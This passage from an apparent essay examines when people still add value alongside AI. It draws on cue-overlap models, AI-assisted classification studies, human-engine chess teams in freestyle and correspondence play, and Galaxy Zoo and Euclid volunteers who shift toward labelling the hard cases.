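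The ideal reasoner still beats the AI when the AI's precision is 7, and Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is never the best choice when people combine information perfectly. This is true only if the person's time is free. The ideal reasoner's advantage at a precision of 7 is 0.0006, the same gain an operator would get by raising the AI's precision to 7.04. A person is necessary only if their step improves the result more than spending the same money and time on more AI would, and few people could do that with so little to add. They had a better chance at a precision of 4, where an ideal reasoner added as much as raising the AI's precision to 4.57.

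### Three routes to automation

What happens on the way to automation depends on overlap. Amin and colleagues find three sequences, and the figures here are for the person in the example:

- **Overlap below 0.5:** the person with the AI does best at first, and the AI alone does best after the crossover. More overlap brings the crossover forward, from a precision of 11.6 when overlap is 0.1 to 3 when it is 0.5.
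- **Overlap between 0.5 and 0.83:** a weak AI makes the person worse, because it mostly repeats what they know and they count it twice. The person alone therefore does best to begin with, then the person with the AI, and finally the AI alone. At an overlap of 0.7, the stage in which the two do best together lasts only from a precision of 1.2 to 2.3.
- **Overlap above 0.83:** the person with the AI never does best. The person alone does best until the AI overtakes them, and after that the AI alone does.

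The upper boundary of 0.83 would be different for a person with more or less expertise, but a strong AI still makes the person redundant. It already has most of the person's cues, and the few it lacks improve the result less than the person worsens it by giving their own estimate too much weight.

### What measured overlap looks like

The same six researchers later estimated overlap from data in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). They used ChatBench, in which online workers answered questions with the help of GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B. This is apparently the same experiment that Riedl and Weidmann analysed. Overlap was only 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama. It was about 0.20 in mathematics, 0.04 in physics and close to zero in moral reasoning.

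With so little overlap, the original model would predict synergy unless the AI were far ahead of the workers. But GPT-4o alone was right 88.4% of the time, and people using it only 85.1%. The main reason was mistrust, which the new model includes. Workers gave the AI's evidence little more than a quarter of the weight it deserved. By Kong and colleagues' formula, people who do this fall behind once the AI's evidence is about 2.3 times as strong as their own, even if there is no overlap at all. Knowing different things from the AI is therefore not enough to keep a person useful. (With a weak AI that mostly repeats what people know, the same mistrust protects them.)

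This result also casts doubt on the synergy Riedl and Weidmann found with GPT-4o, which they scored at 71% accuracy on its own. Much of the difference is probably because Kong and colleagues counted only cases in which the AI gave a definite answer. Whether the workers added anything to GPT-4o seems to depend on how one scores GPT-4o alone.

### People who learn

Amin and colleagues call automation unavoidable only if people don't get better at using AI. To improve, people need to find out whether they or the AI was right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which people adjusted their trust in an adviser only if they learned the correct answers. Without that feedback, an AI that had been wrong every time was as persuasive as one that had always been right. In many jobs, people get such feedback years later or not at all.

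Even perfect learning would have a limited effect. In the worked example, eliminating correlation neglect at an AI precision of 4 reduces the loss from 0.184 to 0.179. If the person and the AI pooled all their separate cues instead of sharing only their final estimates, the loss would fall further, to 0.167. This may be why conversation with an AI looks more promising than accepting or rejecting its advice. Kong and colleagues found a hint of the same thing when they simulated a rule that chose between the worker's answer and Llama's, using only the worker's confidence and Llama's record on the question. The rule did worse than the real workers, who could read Llama's reasoning and judge it. But once the AI has all the person's cues, even someone who combines the evidence perfectly can only match the AI alone. Skill in using AI delays the point at which the person stops being useful, but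 only information that the AI lacks can prevent it.

People can also learn more about the subject itself. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), the unaided accuracy of a pool of fact-checkers rose with practice from 75.1% to 82.7%, after which AI help no longer made them more accurate. The model also predicts this, because an expert has less to gain from any given AI.

Expertise could also decline. MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) summarises another model, by the economist Daron Acemoglu with Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar, in which people who study their own problems also add to shared knowledge. When AI agents solve those problems for them, people study less and shared knowledge shrinks, possibly until little of use is left. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that nobody has measured how strongly people's effort responds to AI, and that the model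 assumes AI cannot produce general knowledge itself. That assumption looks weak now that AI systems are solving open problems in mathematics. If the decline is real, though, people will contribute less when they work with AI than they do today.

### When the AI's pool of cues changes

Even a person who never learns might not be replaced, because the AI could run out of cues before it reaches the crossover. Suppose the AI can never access half of the person's 200 cues. If overlap is still 0.25, the AI's pool contains only 400 cues, so its precision can't exceed 4 and the person with the AI always outperforms the AI alone. To pass the crossover, the AI would need access to about two-thirds of the person's cues.

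The pool of cues may not stay fixed, however. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that overlap can change when AI gains new sensors or kinds of data, or when people shift their attention to other cues. Developers can also look for the cues that experts have and their models lack, rather than gathering cues at random, and a hospital can decide to connect one more database. In the radiology experiment, clinical history brought the radiologists' assessments 4% closer to the panel's. The AI lacked this information because of logistics and privacy law, although the hospital had already recorded it.

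The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could run an economy, because too much depends on "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place" that only people on the spot have. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that AI is removing this obstacle. AI makes old records searchable, learns unspoken skills from recordings of experts at work, and finds patterns that no person could. Once local knowledge is in a database or a trained model, a head office can copy it at almost no cost.

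This began well before modern AI. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields built a system at headquarters that forecast customer traffic and sent each shop instructions on when to mix dough and hand out free samples. "The manager's responsibility is to execute the plan – not to plan", said Debbi Fields, its co-founder. Shop managers presumably knew a lot about their customers, but till records turned out to be a good enough substitute for that knowledge.

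### Which human information lasts

The least durable human advantage is information that is already recorded but that the AI cannot access, such as clinical histories or a firm's old emails. A law might block access for decades, but a change in the law or a new contract could end the advantage suddenly.

People's advantage is a little safer when it comes from information they notice but don't record. Amin and colleagues mention a doctor who sees that a patient looks fatigued. A camera in the consulting room could pick up much of what the doctor sees, so the advantage lasts only until someone installs one and a model learns to interpret the images. Skills that experts can't put into words are also only a temporary advantage, since a model can learn them by watching the experts work.

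Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also discuss rare cases, where an experienced person may recognise something that hardly appears in the training data. They expect this advantage to shrink as AI accumulates more data and learns to generalise from fewer examples. The advantage is also hard to build a job around, because someone has to recognise that a case is rare before sending it to the expert.

A person's information advantage over an AI lasts longer if the information is new every day and expensive to capture. A developer needs to collect an archive only once, but to know the state of every boiler in a city today, it would need a working sensor in every basement. Asking the caretakers may be cheaper for a long time, but their advantage depends on the price of sensors, which can fall.

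As AI improves, people will remain useful longest for information that doesn't exist until they supply it. A patient may have to decide how much pain they would accept for another year of life, and no sensor can record that decision before they make it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that models already predict common tastes well but do worse with unusual ones. A better model might guess the patient's answer correctly more often, but the patient can still change their mind.

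The patient and the caretaker can contribute what they know by telling the AI, without making the final estimate themselves. The AI can combine their answers with its other evidence, and a well-designed system would not count shared evidence twice. So even the most durable human information supports a narrower role than proponents of human computation had in mind. Law and von Ahn's textbook excluded people who merely carry a sensor, and a caretaker who reads out a boiler gauge comes close to that.

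## Choosing between machines: human-computer teams in chess

A chess player and an engine, a program that analyses positions and chooses moves, both see the whole board. The player has no information that the engine lacks, so the player can help only by judging some positions better than the engine does. That makes chess a hard test of what people can contribute. It is also well documented, because people have competed in teams with engines since 1998 and the results are public.

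### From León to freestyle

Garry Kasparov was world champion when he lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in May 1997. He then proposed that people and computers play on the same side, which he called *advanced chess*. He hoped for games without blunders, in which the computer would check the tactics and the person would plan. He tried the idea in June 1998, in a six-game match against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain. Each player had an hour per game and a computer running the engine Fritz 5.

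In the first experiment with human-computer teams, Kasparov and Topalov each played with an engine, and the match ended 3–3. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at fast chess without computers. He later wrote that the machine had wiped out his advantage in calculation. The engines seem to have evened out the difference between the two players.

*Freestyle chess*, played over the internet, removed the remaining restrictions. An entrant could be a person, an engine, or a centaur team with any number of people and engines. From 2005 to 2008 the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight freestyle tournaments, usually called the PAL/CSS events, with 132,000 euros in prizes. Grandmasters with strong computers entered the first one, but two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with several engines running on ordinary PCs.

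In 2010 Kasparov drew a conclusion from this that people still quote: a weak player with a machine and a good process beats a strong machine on its own, and also beats a strong player with a machine and a worse process. The idea soon spread beyond chess. In 2016 the US deputy defence secretary, Robert Work, was talking about "centaur warfighting". As late as 2018 the writer James Bridle claimed that an average player with an average computer could beat the most sophisticated supercomputer.

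Centaurs won seven of the eight events, which is a good record but doesn't fully support the claim in *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) that a centaur team consistently took first place. The exception was the second event, won by an entry called Zorchamp, for which the list of winners names only the chess machine Hydra as the player. Vasik Rajlich, who wrote Rybka, one of the strongest engines of the time, won the third and the sixth. His wins are poor evidence that weak players with good processes can succeed, since few people can have known an engine better. Jiri Dufek, Dagh Nielsen, Anson Williams and Eros Riccio won four more. The list also doesn't show how many entrants were centaurs, and if most of them were, a centaur would usually have won anyway.

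Kasparov's point about strong players has better support. Shoresh and Loewenstein cite a comparison by Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, which found no relationship between people's results in ordinary tournaments and their results in freestyle ones. Krakowski and colleagues speculated that good centaurs had skills other than playing chess, such as configuring the machine and analysing data.

### What the person did

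The person on such a team chose the opening, picked a move when the engines recommended different ones or rated several about equally, and told the engines which positions to examine for longer. Jon Edwards, an American who won the world correspondence chess title in 2022, has described all of this in detail.

Openings matter because engines rate most sensible ones as level, which leaves the person free to choose what sort of game to play. Edwards (2023), in *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship*, advises White to keep the pieces on the board and the pawns locked in place, even when the engine's evaluation is exactly 0.00. An opening with many forced exchanges makes it easy for the opponent's computer to draw. As Black, he sought that easy draw himself. In an interview with Carter (2022), in *GM Jon Edwards 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, he said that he had played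 through every game his opponents had ever played and worked out where each new game was likely to go. That information isn't in the position on the board, though an engine's operator could also collect it by computer.

The best example of directing an engine comes from a game Edwards played in 2017 against Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence champion. An engine cannot examine every line equally deeply, so it spends little time on moves that look bad early on. On move 12 Edwards played a bishop move that seemed to lose a knight three moves later. Engines rejected it, even after running for days. But Edwards had written a book about a particular bishop sacrifice, and knew the sacrifice would be available on move 16. When he started the engine from that later position, it rated White as winning. Lobanov, who had often played this opening and had a computer of his own, didn't realise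 he was in trouble until it was too late.

This is a clear case of human correction, because Edwards overruled the engine and the engine was wrong. He could also easily check his idea before relying on it, by running the position forward four moves. The doctors in the clinical studies couldn't see in advance how a patient would fare. But Edwards's opportunity came from a flaw in how engines searched, and better engines have fewer such flaws.

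### Measuring the quality of the moves

Tournament wins depend partly on luck, so Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, evaluated the moves themselves. He first used the engine Rybka 3, but this may have favoured the many freestyle teams that had used earlier versions of Rybka. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013), he instead used Stockfish 4, a newer engine. When the tournaments took place, only its ancestor, Glaurung, existed.

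His data set has 4,374 data points, each covering at least 100 moves, and 850 of them come from the PAL/CSS events. He compared these with 849 from engines playing alone in the same years. For each data point, he calculated how often the moves matched Stockfish's first choice and how much they lowered Stockfish's evaluation of the position on average. If both groups had played equally well, each would have filled about half the places at the top of the rankings.

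Ranked by how often their moves matched Stockfish's choice, freestyle entrants took 8 of the top 10 places, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. Ranked by average error, they took not quite half of the top places. The rankings can differ because average error is the share of moves that differ from Stockfish's choice multiplied by the average loss on those moves. With invented numbers, a team that differs on 40% of its moves and loses 0.10 pawns each time loses 0.04 pawns per move overall, as does an engine that differs on 50% and loses 0.08. The best freestyle teams seem to have found the top move more often but lost more when they missed it.

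A plausible reason is that they consulted several engines. A move that several engines recommend is likely to be one that a later, stronger engine would also recommend, while a person who overrules all of them can make a serious mistake. Another problem with the comparison is that the freestyle group includes some engines that entered alone. The engines with the lowest average error also played long test matches with two hours for the first 40 moves, whereas freestyle entrants had 60 to 90 minutes plus a few seconds for each move. The extra time could explain some of the engines' advantage.

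So even when centaurs were winning, it wasn't clear that they played better chess than engines. The economist Tyler Cowen, who saw similar figures while writing a book that discusses freestyle chess, thought by 2013 that centaurs' advantage was becoming hard to detect. Kasparov still disagreed in 2017, saying that a centaur with a suitable operator could outperform the best machines. That year an engine called Zor won the Ultimate Challenge, a freestyle tournament with $20,000 in prize money, and the best centaur came third.

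### Correspondence chess runs out of winners

In correspondence chess, players have about five days per move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets them use engines. It is a good place to look for a human contribution because players have time to think about every move, run several engines and challenge their suggestions.

Wins used to be common. Hans Berliner won 12 more games than he lost in the 5th world championship final, in the 1960s. Marjan Šemrl won the 24th, which ended in 2011, with six wins (ICCF, *World Championship 24 Final*), and Aleksandr Dronov won the 29th with only three (ICCF, *World Championship 29 Final*). The table tracks draws. Its first three rows come from Nickel (2015), *Correspondence Chess*, an open letter in which a leading player warned that the game was losing its point. The last two come from Tani (2025) and Tani (2026), both titled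 *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*.

| Final | Years | Games drawn | Champion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26th | 2010–2014 | 110 of 135 finished by June 2015 (81.5%) | Ron Langeveld |
| 27th | 2011–2014 | 120 of 136 (88.2%) | Aleksandr Dronov |
| 28th | 2013–2016 | 109 of 121 finished by June 2015 (90.1%) | Leonardo Ljubičić |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 119 of 136 (87.5%) | Jon Edwards, on tie-break |
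| 33rd | 2022–2025 | 126 of 136 (92.6%) | ten joint champions |
| 34th | since December 2024 | every game finished by August 2026 | undecided |

The figure for the 32nd final overstates how lively the chess was. Edwards won two games and drew 14. One win was against Steffen Bock, who withdrew from the tournament and so lost 13 games. The other was against Miroslav Michálek, who gave away a knight. Edwards attributes this to a clerical error.

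Of the 120 games that didn't involve Bock, four had a winner. According to *Stockfish vs. Stockfish* (2023), a blog post by an English correspondence player with a master's title, two of the four were decided by one-move blunders, including Michálek's, and a third ended when a player resigned a level position. The fourth was an ordinary win by Sergey Osipov against Thomas Schwetlick. Edwards and three others tied for first on nine points. Edwards took the title on a tie-break that gives more credit for beating higher-placed opponents, because Michálek, whom he had beaten, finished half a point above the players his rivals beat.

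Dronov died during the 33rd final, and ten of his opponents received a win against him. All the other games were draws, so those ten players shared the title. Only 15 players started the 34th final, because the organisers couldn't find 17 who had qualified and wanted to play. By 23 August 2026 the players had finished 54% of their games, and Tani reported that all of these were "unfortunately" draws.

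A few games below the final still have a winner, but rarely because of human skill. In *ELO rating*, a discussion on the chess site Lichess, one contributor counted 136 draws and one win in the 2024 Candidates' tournaments, the stage before the final. The loser had played a terrible move that wasn't among the engine's first five suggestions. Another contributor cited a loss in a qualifying game as evidence that engines could still go wrong after five days, but even a weak engine immediately found the right move, which the player had ignored.

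Computing power may also matter less than it did. Edwards wrote that Russian players had finished near the bottom of the Correspondence Olympiad mainly because sanctions kept them from buying powerful computers. But three of the ten champions of the 33rd final, which began after those sanctions, are Russian.

### The game that Edwards didn't win

Edwards argues that people still contribute. He told Carter that humans are "far better than machines at long term planning" when the pawns are locked. As evidence, he cites his 119-move game against Osipov in the 32nd final.

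Edwards wanted to force Osipov to advance a particular pawn, which would have let Edwards double his rooks elsewhere on the board and break through. He said the engines' evaluations were wrong on most moves because the plan was far too deep for them. After 37 moves of manoeuvring, Osipov pushed the pawn one square, and Edwards believed he could force it forward again. But that would have taken more than 50 moves, and chess allows a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. Edwards tried another way, and the game was drawn.

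The story suggests that Edwards had an idea the engines lacked, but it doesn't show that the idea was good enough to win, and he hasn't found a winning line since. He had two servers that could evaluate nearly 100 million positions per second, and he spent thousands of hours on this one game, many of them in 12-hour days. If he had accepted his engine's moves, he would probably also have drawn.

Edwards was less confident when he wrote for computer scientists. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), he says that his earlier wins came from research that went beyond what the engines of the time could calculate, and that neural networks have changed this. Older engines mostly searched huge numbers of moves. Newer ones also use a network trained to evaluate a position without searching ahead. Edwards checked his favourite old games with the new engines and found serious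 errors in almost all of them. He now describes long manoeuvring behind locked pawns as people's main remaining hope.

### A simulated centaur

To study how a person could help an engine that plays much better than they do, Shoresh and Loewenstein built centaurs out of two programs. Maia, which learned only from human games, stood in for the person. They used a version that imitates a strong amateur with a rating of 1900. Leela, the engine, learned only by playing against itself. Both programs chose each move from the current position alone, without looking ahead.

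When Maia and Leela picked the same move, the team played it. When they differed, a third program, the *manager*, chose between the two moves. Each team played 1,000 games against Stockfish, starting from each of 500 openings once as White and once as Black. A win counted 1 and a draw 0.5, so a team that always drew would average 0.5 per game.

In the first experiment the partners were about equally strong:

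| Who chose the moves | Score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Team, with Stockfish choosing after a shallow search | 0.48 |
| Team, with Stockfish choosing, best result | 0.50 |
| Team, with a manager trained on game results | 0.54 |
| Team, with a near-perfect selector | 0.80 |

A manager that chose at random scored between Leela and Maia, so variety alone wasn't enough. The trained manager saw only the position, not the two suggested moves. It learned from game results which kinds of position suited which partner, and it did better in the role than Stockfish, a far stronger player. Stockfish probably did worse because it judged each move as though it would play the rest of the game itself, and so chose some moves that its partners couldn't follow up.

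This fits Kasparov's claim that choosing well between machines is a skill separate from playing well. The team beat both its members. But nobody who owned that version of Stockfish would have used it as a manager, because at the deeper setting it would have scored 0.94 playing by itself, more than the team did.

Shoresh and Loewenstein then replaced Leela with increasingly strong versions, strengthening the opponent each time so that Leela alone scored about 0.5. The trained manager and Stockfish each still produced a team better than Leela with the first of these versions, but neither did with the two strongest. The near-perfect selector improved on even the strongest Leela.

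So a much weaker partner can still suggest moves that would change the result, but they are rare, and the selector chose Maia's move only occasionally. A real manager has to recognise those few moves among the many more where Leela's suggestion is better, and each wrong choice makes the team's play worse. The radiologists had the same problem with their knee scans. A centaur who can't tell when to choose Maia's move would do better to always play Leela's.

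It is unclear how much of that potential comes from human-like judgement. The selector played out both suggested moves against an exact copy of the opponent before choosing, which no person can do. With that information, it would probably gain from almost any partner that sometimes suggested a different move. This could be checked by giving the selector two slightly different versions of Leela and no Maia. Only the extra gain from having Maia would measure what human-like judgement adds.

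The study also weakens the idea that simple rules could determine when to trust the person. In a 1982 experiment, Bratko and Kopec found that machines were better at tactics while people were better at positional problems, especially those about pawn structures. Edwards says nearly the same today. Shoresh and Loewenstein compared the positions where their trained manager chose Maia with those where it chose Leela, using the number of pawn groups, the king's freedom to move and other traditional measures. None of these made much difference by itself, and a simple weighted sum produced no synergy, though a complicated combination did help. Still, Maia imitates an amateur moving instantly, so these results can't refute the view of a world champion who spends days on a move.

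### Engines that make good partners

Another approach is to change the engine instead of the person. Players often follow an engine's strong suggestion and then don't know how to continue. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, built engines to avoid this problem and tested them in two kinds of team game. The engine's weak partner was a version of Maia that imitates players in roughly the bottom fifth on Lichess.

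In the first game, a coin toss before each move decided whether the strong or the weak partner played it, and the two couldn't consult. In the second, called hand and brain, the strong partner named a type of piece and the weak partner chose a move with it. In both games, each new engine and its weak partner played against Leela and an identical weak partner.

All of the new engines beat Leela when they played with partners. The best scores were 66% in the coin-toss game and 60% in hand and brain. In ordinary chess, without partners, the new engines lost badly to Leela. The engine that did best in the coin-toss game scored 14%, and the one that did best in hand and brain scored 0.5%.

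In the coin-toss game, the new engine's own moves were slightly worse than Leela's, losing an average of 1.37 percentage points of winning chances compared with 1.16. But its weak partner's moves lost 3.37 points, while those of Leela's partner lost 4.21. The engine was choosing positions its partner could handle and setting traps for the other team's weak player.

This is good news for anyone who has to keep a person in the process, since the best AI for working alone may not be the best AI for working with people. But it doesn't make the person necessary, because the team wouldn't need the weak partner if the rules let Leela play every move. The rules of both games force the weak partner to move, and Hamade and colleagues measured how well an engine limits the damage from those moves.

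### Do the draws hide a human advantage?

Another possible explanation for the decline in correspondence chess is that games between very strong players tend towards a draw. Two teams that never make a losing mistake will draw every game, even if one of them is better. The 126 draws in the 33rd final could therefore hide differences between people, or between people with engines and engines alone.

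Better play has long produced more draws, with or without computers. The Spectator compares an old 20-game match, in which three-quarters of the games had a winner, with Magnus Carlsen's five world championship matches, in which fewer than a quarter of the slow games did.

Engine developers get around the same difficulty by starting their test games from unbalanced openings, which give White about an even chance of winning or drawing. The engines play each opening twice, swapping colours. If they are equally good, they should usually get the same result with White and finish level. If one wins with White and draws with Black, it has played better. The Top Chess Engine Championship uses openings like these and still produces clear winners. So engines that look identical from the normal starting position can differ in strength, and a human advantage might be hidden in the same way.

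Edwards attributes the draws in correspondence chess to the huge amount of time the best players put into learning how to work with engines. He says casual observers who think they could draw with correspondence players by running Stockfish on a laptop have "created a fantasy", and he invites them to prove they can. A contributor to *ELO rating* also thinks people are essential in the opening, because the number of possible positions is greatest when few pieces have been captured.

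*Stockfish vs. Stockfish* disagrees, despite its author's decades of experience. He thinks a skilled centaur is at most very slightly stronger than an engine. He would expect a draw from any sound opening if he and Stockfish played a beginner who plays every move Stockfish suggests. His two games in the previous season's county competition, against someone much weaker than himself, were both draws.

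A fairly simple test would match an engine playing alone against an expert who can use the same engine in any way they like, with identical computers and equal time. The games would start from unbalanced openings, each played with both colours. If the expert's team scored more than half the points, the human was contributing something that did not show in the draws. If the two sides came out level, the team's strength came from the engine.

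To test whether the expert is necessary, you would also have to give the lone engine extra computing worth as much as the expert's time. Two thousand hours at $20 an hour would pay for $40,000 of computing. That might help very little, as the Russian players' results suggest, but then the expert's hours may not help much either.

The test would be slow because it needs many games. If half the games are drawn and the others split evenly, it would take around 200 games to detect an expert who raises the score from 50% to 55%, and around 5,000 to detect a rise to 51%. A world championship final has 136 games and takes two or three years. A contributor to *ELO rating* suggested an easier version, entering correspondence tournaments and playing whatever Stockfish recommends after three minutes, but he didn't know anyone willing to do it.

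Current reforms won't settle the question. *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) describes a tournament that began in November 2025, in which a player who draws with extra material gets three points and the opponent gets one, instead of two each. Players in a forum thread begun by Uski (2025), *ICCF tries to value draws*, discuss another correspondence event that starts from unbalanced openings. Both events could separate better players from worse ones, but they can't show whether the better players improve on the engine unless someone enters an engine that plays without a human. Ordinary games are also unlikely to become decisive again. Larry Kaufman, who helped develop the engine Komodo, supports changing the rules on draws. In a thread begun by Kaan, *The 100 pct draw problem in ICCF (top) correspondence chess*, he warns that even ten times as many wins might be a tiny percentage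 of correspondence games.

Until someone runs the test, it seems most likely that any remaining human advantage is very small. If people regularly found ideas that their engines missed, a few of those ideas should have won games in the last two finals, as Edwards's bishop move did in 2017. But the 32nd final had one ordinary win and the 33rd had none, and the visible human interventions were mostly mistakes. A hidden advantage that still ends in a draw also makes no difference to someone who only wants the result.

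### How far chess generalises

Chess is unusually bad for people in one respect, because nearly all the relevant information is on the board. People can rarely contribute information that doesn't exist until they supply it, which was the advantage that lasted longest in the last section. The human in a centaur can help only by thinking better than the engine, and engines kept improving at that. A doctor's work is different because some of the relevant information, such as how much pain a patient will accept, doesn't exist until the patient decides.

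Chess also gives a quick and undisputed score. Leela could learn from millions of games against itself without anyone judging which side had won. Developers can do something similar wherever a computer can check the answer, such as with a formal proof or a program that must pass a set of tests. It will be harder to train an AI on tasks where experts argue for years about whether the work was any good, but it will also be harder to show that the person is improving anything on those tasks.

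Chess differs from most work because games can be drawn. Once an engine never loses, neither further improvement nor human help matters. Medicine and engineering have no such limit, so a small improvement from a person might remain valuable there, but an AI can also keep getting further ahead.

The timeline is probably the most useful evidence from chess, though it is not a forecast. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. Centaurs were winning freestyle tournaments between 2005 and 2008 against machines that were already better than any person, so people remained useful for some time after machines overtook them. An engine won the Ultimate Challenge in 2017, and by 2025 the world's best centaurs could no longer beat one another. Licklider expected a fairly long period of joint work before machines took over, and in chess that period lasted about two decades.

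## Citizen science: from classifying everything to labelling the hard cases

Volunteers in scientific research took on a new task as computer models learned their old one, whereas chess players had nothing left to do in the game once they could no longer improve on an engine's moves. Researchers began asking the volunteers to label examples for the models, and later to label only a small selection of examples. Astronomy has the best record of this change, because the Galaxy Zoo project has been asking members of the public about the shapes of galaxies since 2007.

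### Forty opinions per galaxy

A galaxy's shape is a clue to its history. For instance, a trail of stars suggests a past collision. By 2007 the Sloan Digital Sky Survey had photographed nearly 900,000 galaxies bright enough to classify, but software couldn't reliably recognise a spiral arm. Kevin Schawinski, a student at Oxford, had sorted about 50,000 of the galaxies by eye. He and the astronomer Chris Lintott then helped put the pictures on a website, where about 100,000 people made some 40 million classifications, roughly 40 per galaxy.

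In later versions, volunteers answer a tree of questions. They first say whether the galaxy is smooth or has features, and those who see features might then count its spiral arms. Butterworth and Spindler (2026), in *The effects of image augmentations when training machine learning models in astronomy*, explain that the answer with the most votes becomes the label, and its share of the votes measures confidence. If 28 of 40 people see features, the label is "featured" and the vote fraction is 0.7. Chance alone typically shifts such a fraction by about 0.07 with 40 voters and by about 0.2 with five.

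Some versions also give less weight to volunteers who often disagree with everyone else. The formula in *Galaxy Zoo* (Pearson, Dickinson and colleagues, 2025) gives a weight of 1 to volunteers whose average agreement with others, *k*, is at least 0.6, and a weight of (*k*/0.6)^8.5 to anyone else. Someone with an agreement of 0.5 would count for about a fifth of a vote. In practice, the formula mostly removed a few people who kept answering "star or artifact" because that took them straight to the next picture. Pearson and colleagues added a follow-up question to that answer, the behaviour stopped, and they didn't need the weights.

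### How Zoobot learns and what it asks for

Collecting forty votes per galaxy became too slow as surveys grew. It would have taken about eight years for the 314,000 galaxies in *Galaxy Zoo DECaLS* (Walmsley, Lintott and colleagues, 2021). The team used the volunteers' votes to train a neural network, now known as Zoobot, to predict what fraction of volunteers would give each answer. Its predictions were about as accurate as the votes of 5 to 15 volunteers, depending on the question. Where the volunteers largely agreed, its answer matched theirs about 99% of the time.

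Zoobot can't beat the crowd on this measure, because the crowd's answer counts as correct. If most people mistake a faint spiral for a smooth galaxy, Zoobot will learn to do the same.

Active learning reduces the number of votes needed to train a model by having people label the examples that would improve it most. Astronomers first tried it on galaxy shapes in *Galaxy Zoo* (2019), using old votes to simulate the process. In each round, the model makes predictions, a formula selects the most useful galaxies, volunteers label them, and the astronomers retrain the model. Walmsley and colleagues began doing this with live volunteers in June 2019, collecting 40 votes for each selected galaxy and at least five for each of the others.

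The formula doesn't just pick galaxies whose votes are likely to be split, since some pictures are ambiguous to everyone. The astronomers run the network many times with random parts of it switched off, which is roughly like consulting many slightly different models. They then look for galaxies on which these versions confidently disagree:

information from a label = uncertainty of the average prediction − average uncertainty of the separate predictions

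Suppose half the versions of the model give a 95% chance that a volunteer will see features and the other half give 5%. The average is 50%, which has an uncertainty of 1 bit, the same as a coin toss. Each version's own prediction is nearly certain, with an uncertainty of only 0.29 bits. One vote would therefore supply the difference, 0.71 bits, as information about which versions are right. If every version gave 50%, both uncertainties would be 1 bit and a vote would supply no such information.

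Pearson and colleagues used a simpler rule in the Cosmic Dawn project, which ran from October 2022 to May 2023. Volunteers classified the first 16,671 images without help. For the next 30,676, Zoobot withdrew an image once it predicted with 90% confidence that fewer than a fifth of volunteers would see features. The astronomers retrained Zoobot every week on the new votes. It withdrew 77.8% of the images early, including 528 that no volunteer saw. The average image needed 14 votes instead of 40, and the volunteers saw fewer featureless blobs.

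### The share that people see

Euclid, a European space telescope, will photograph about 100 million galaxies in enough detail to show features such as spiral arms. In *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1). First visual morphology catalogue*, Walmsley, Huertas-Company and colleagues (2025) report that 9,976 volunteers contributed 2.9 million annotations of 114,000 of these galaxies. Most of the 114,000 were seen by only five volunteers each, so the total must count each answer in the branching series of questions separately.

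Five votes give little information about a single galaxy, but the astronomers wanted to train a model, and they expected it to learn more from many different galaxies with noisy labels than from a few with precise ones. They do not expect scientists to use the volunteers' answers directly. For example, *Euclid* (2026), a paper on galaxies in clusters, used Zoobot's predicted vote fractions.

The table shows how the volunteers' share of the work has changed. It includes two projects discussed below, a search for radio galaxies and a search for gravitational lenses.

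| Project | Objects to sort | Objects volunteers saw or were to see | Share | People per object seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy Zoo, from 2007 | about 900,000 | all | 100% | about 40 |
| DECaLS, 2015–2020 | 314,000 | all | 100% | about 5, or 30 and over |
| Cosmic Dawn, second batch, 2023 | 30,676 | 30,148 | 98% | about 14 |
| Radio Galaxy Zoo EMU, first phase, from 2024 | 287,555 | 6,230 | 2% | not reported |
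| Euclid galaxy shapes, 2025 | about 100 million | 114,000 | 0.1% | mostly 5 |
| Euclid gravitational lenses, 2026 | 68 million | about 270,000 | 0.4% | 6 to 25 at first |

People have examined the shape of about one Euclid galaxy in 880. Showing all 100 million Euclid galaxies to 40 people each would take about 6,000 times as much volunteer effort as the 2025 project. Volunteers had looked at no more than about 2 million galaxies in all the Galaxy Zoo projects of the previous 15 years combined.

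Walmsley and colleagues argue that this makes volunteers "even more vital", because each annotation now improves a model that classifies every galaxy. Each annotation is worth more, but the model also needs fewer new ones. Zoobot had already learned from about 100 million annotations in earlier projects, so the astronomers only had to train a final layer to adapt it to Euclid. One month of volunteering was enough for the first version. The software now measures each new galaxy without human involvement, which makes it an autonomous system that people trained.

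### Where volunteers still do the sorting

People are still a routine part of Euclid's search for gravitational lenses, galaxies whose gravity bends the light of something behind them into arcs or rings. *Euclid Lens Identification Pipeline and Scientific Exploration (ECLIPSE) A* (Lines, Holloway and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for the telescope's first full data release. Five neural networks scored 68 million objects. The astronomers then gave 6,975 volunteers the 220,000 most promising, along with 50,000 chosen at random to estimate how many lenses the networks were missing. About 30,000 candidates went on to 67 experts, who judged 15,072 of them to be sure or probable lenses, more than all previous catalogues combined.

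The networks are still worse than experts at telling lenses from lookalikes, so the human stages seem useful. Holloway and Verma (2026), in *Euclid Lens Identification Pipeline and Scientific Exploration (ECLIPSE) B*, found that the staged search helps to find as many lenses as possible with minimal human inspection. But people also miss many lenses. Of 549 candidates that astronomers had already reported in this part of the sky and still considered plausible, the networks rejected 44 and the volunteers rejected 66, although the volunteers saw fewer of them.

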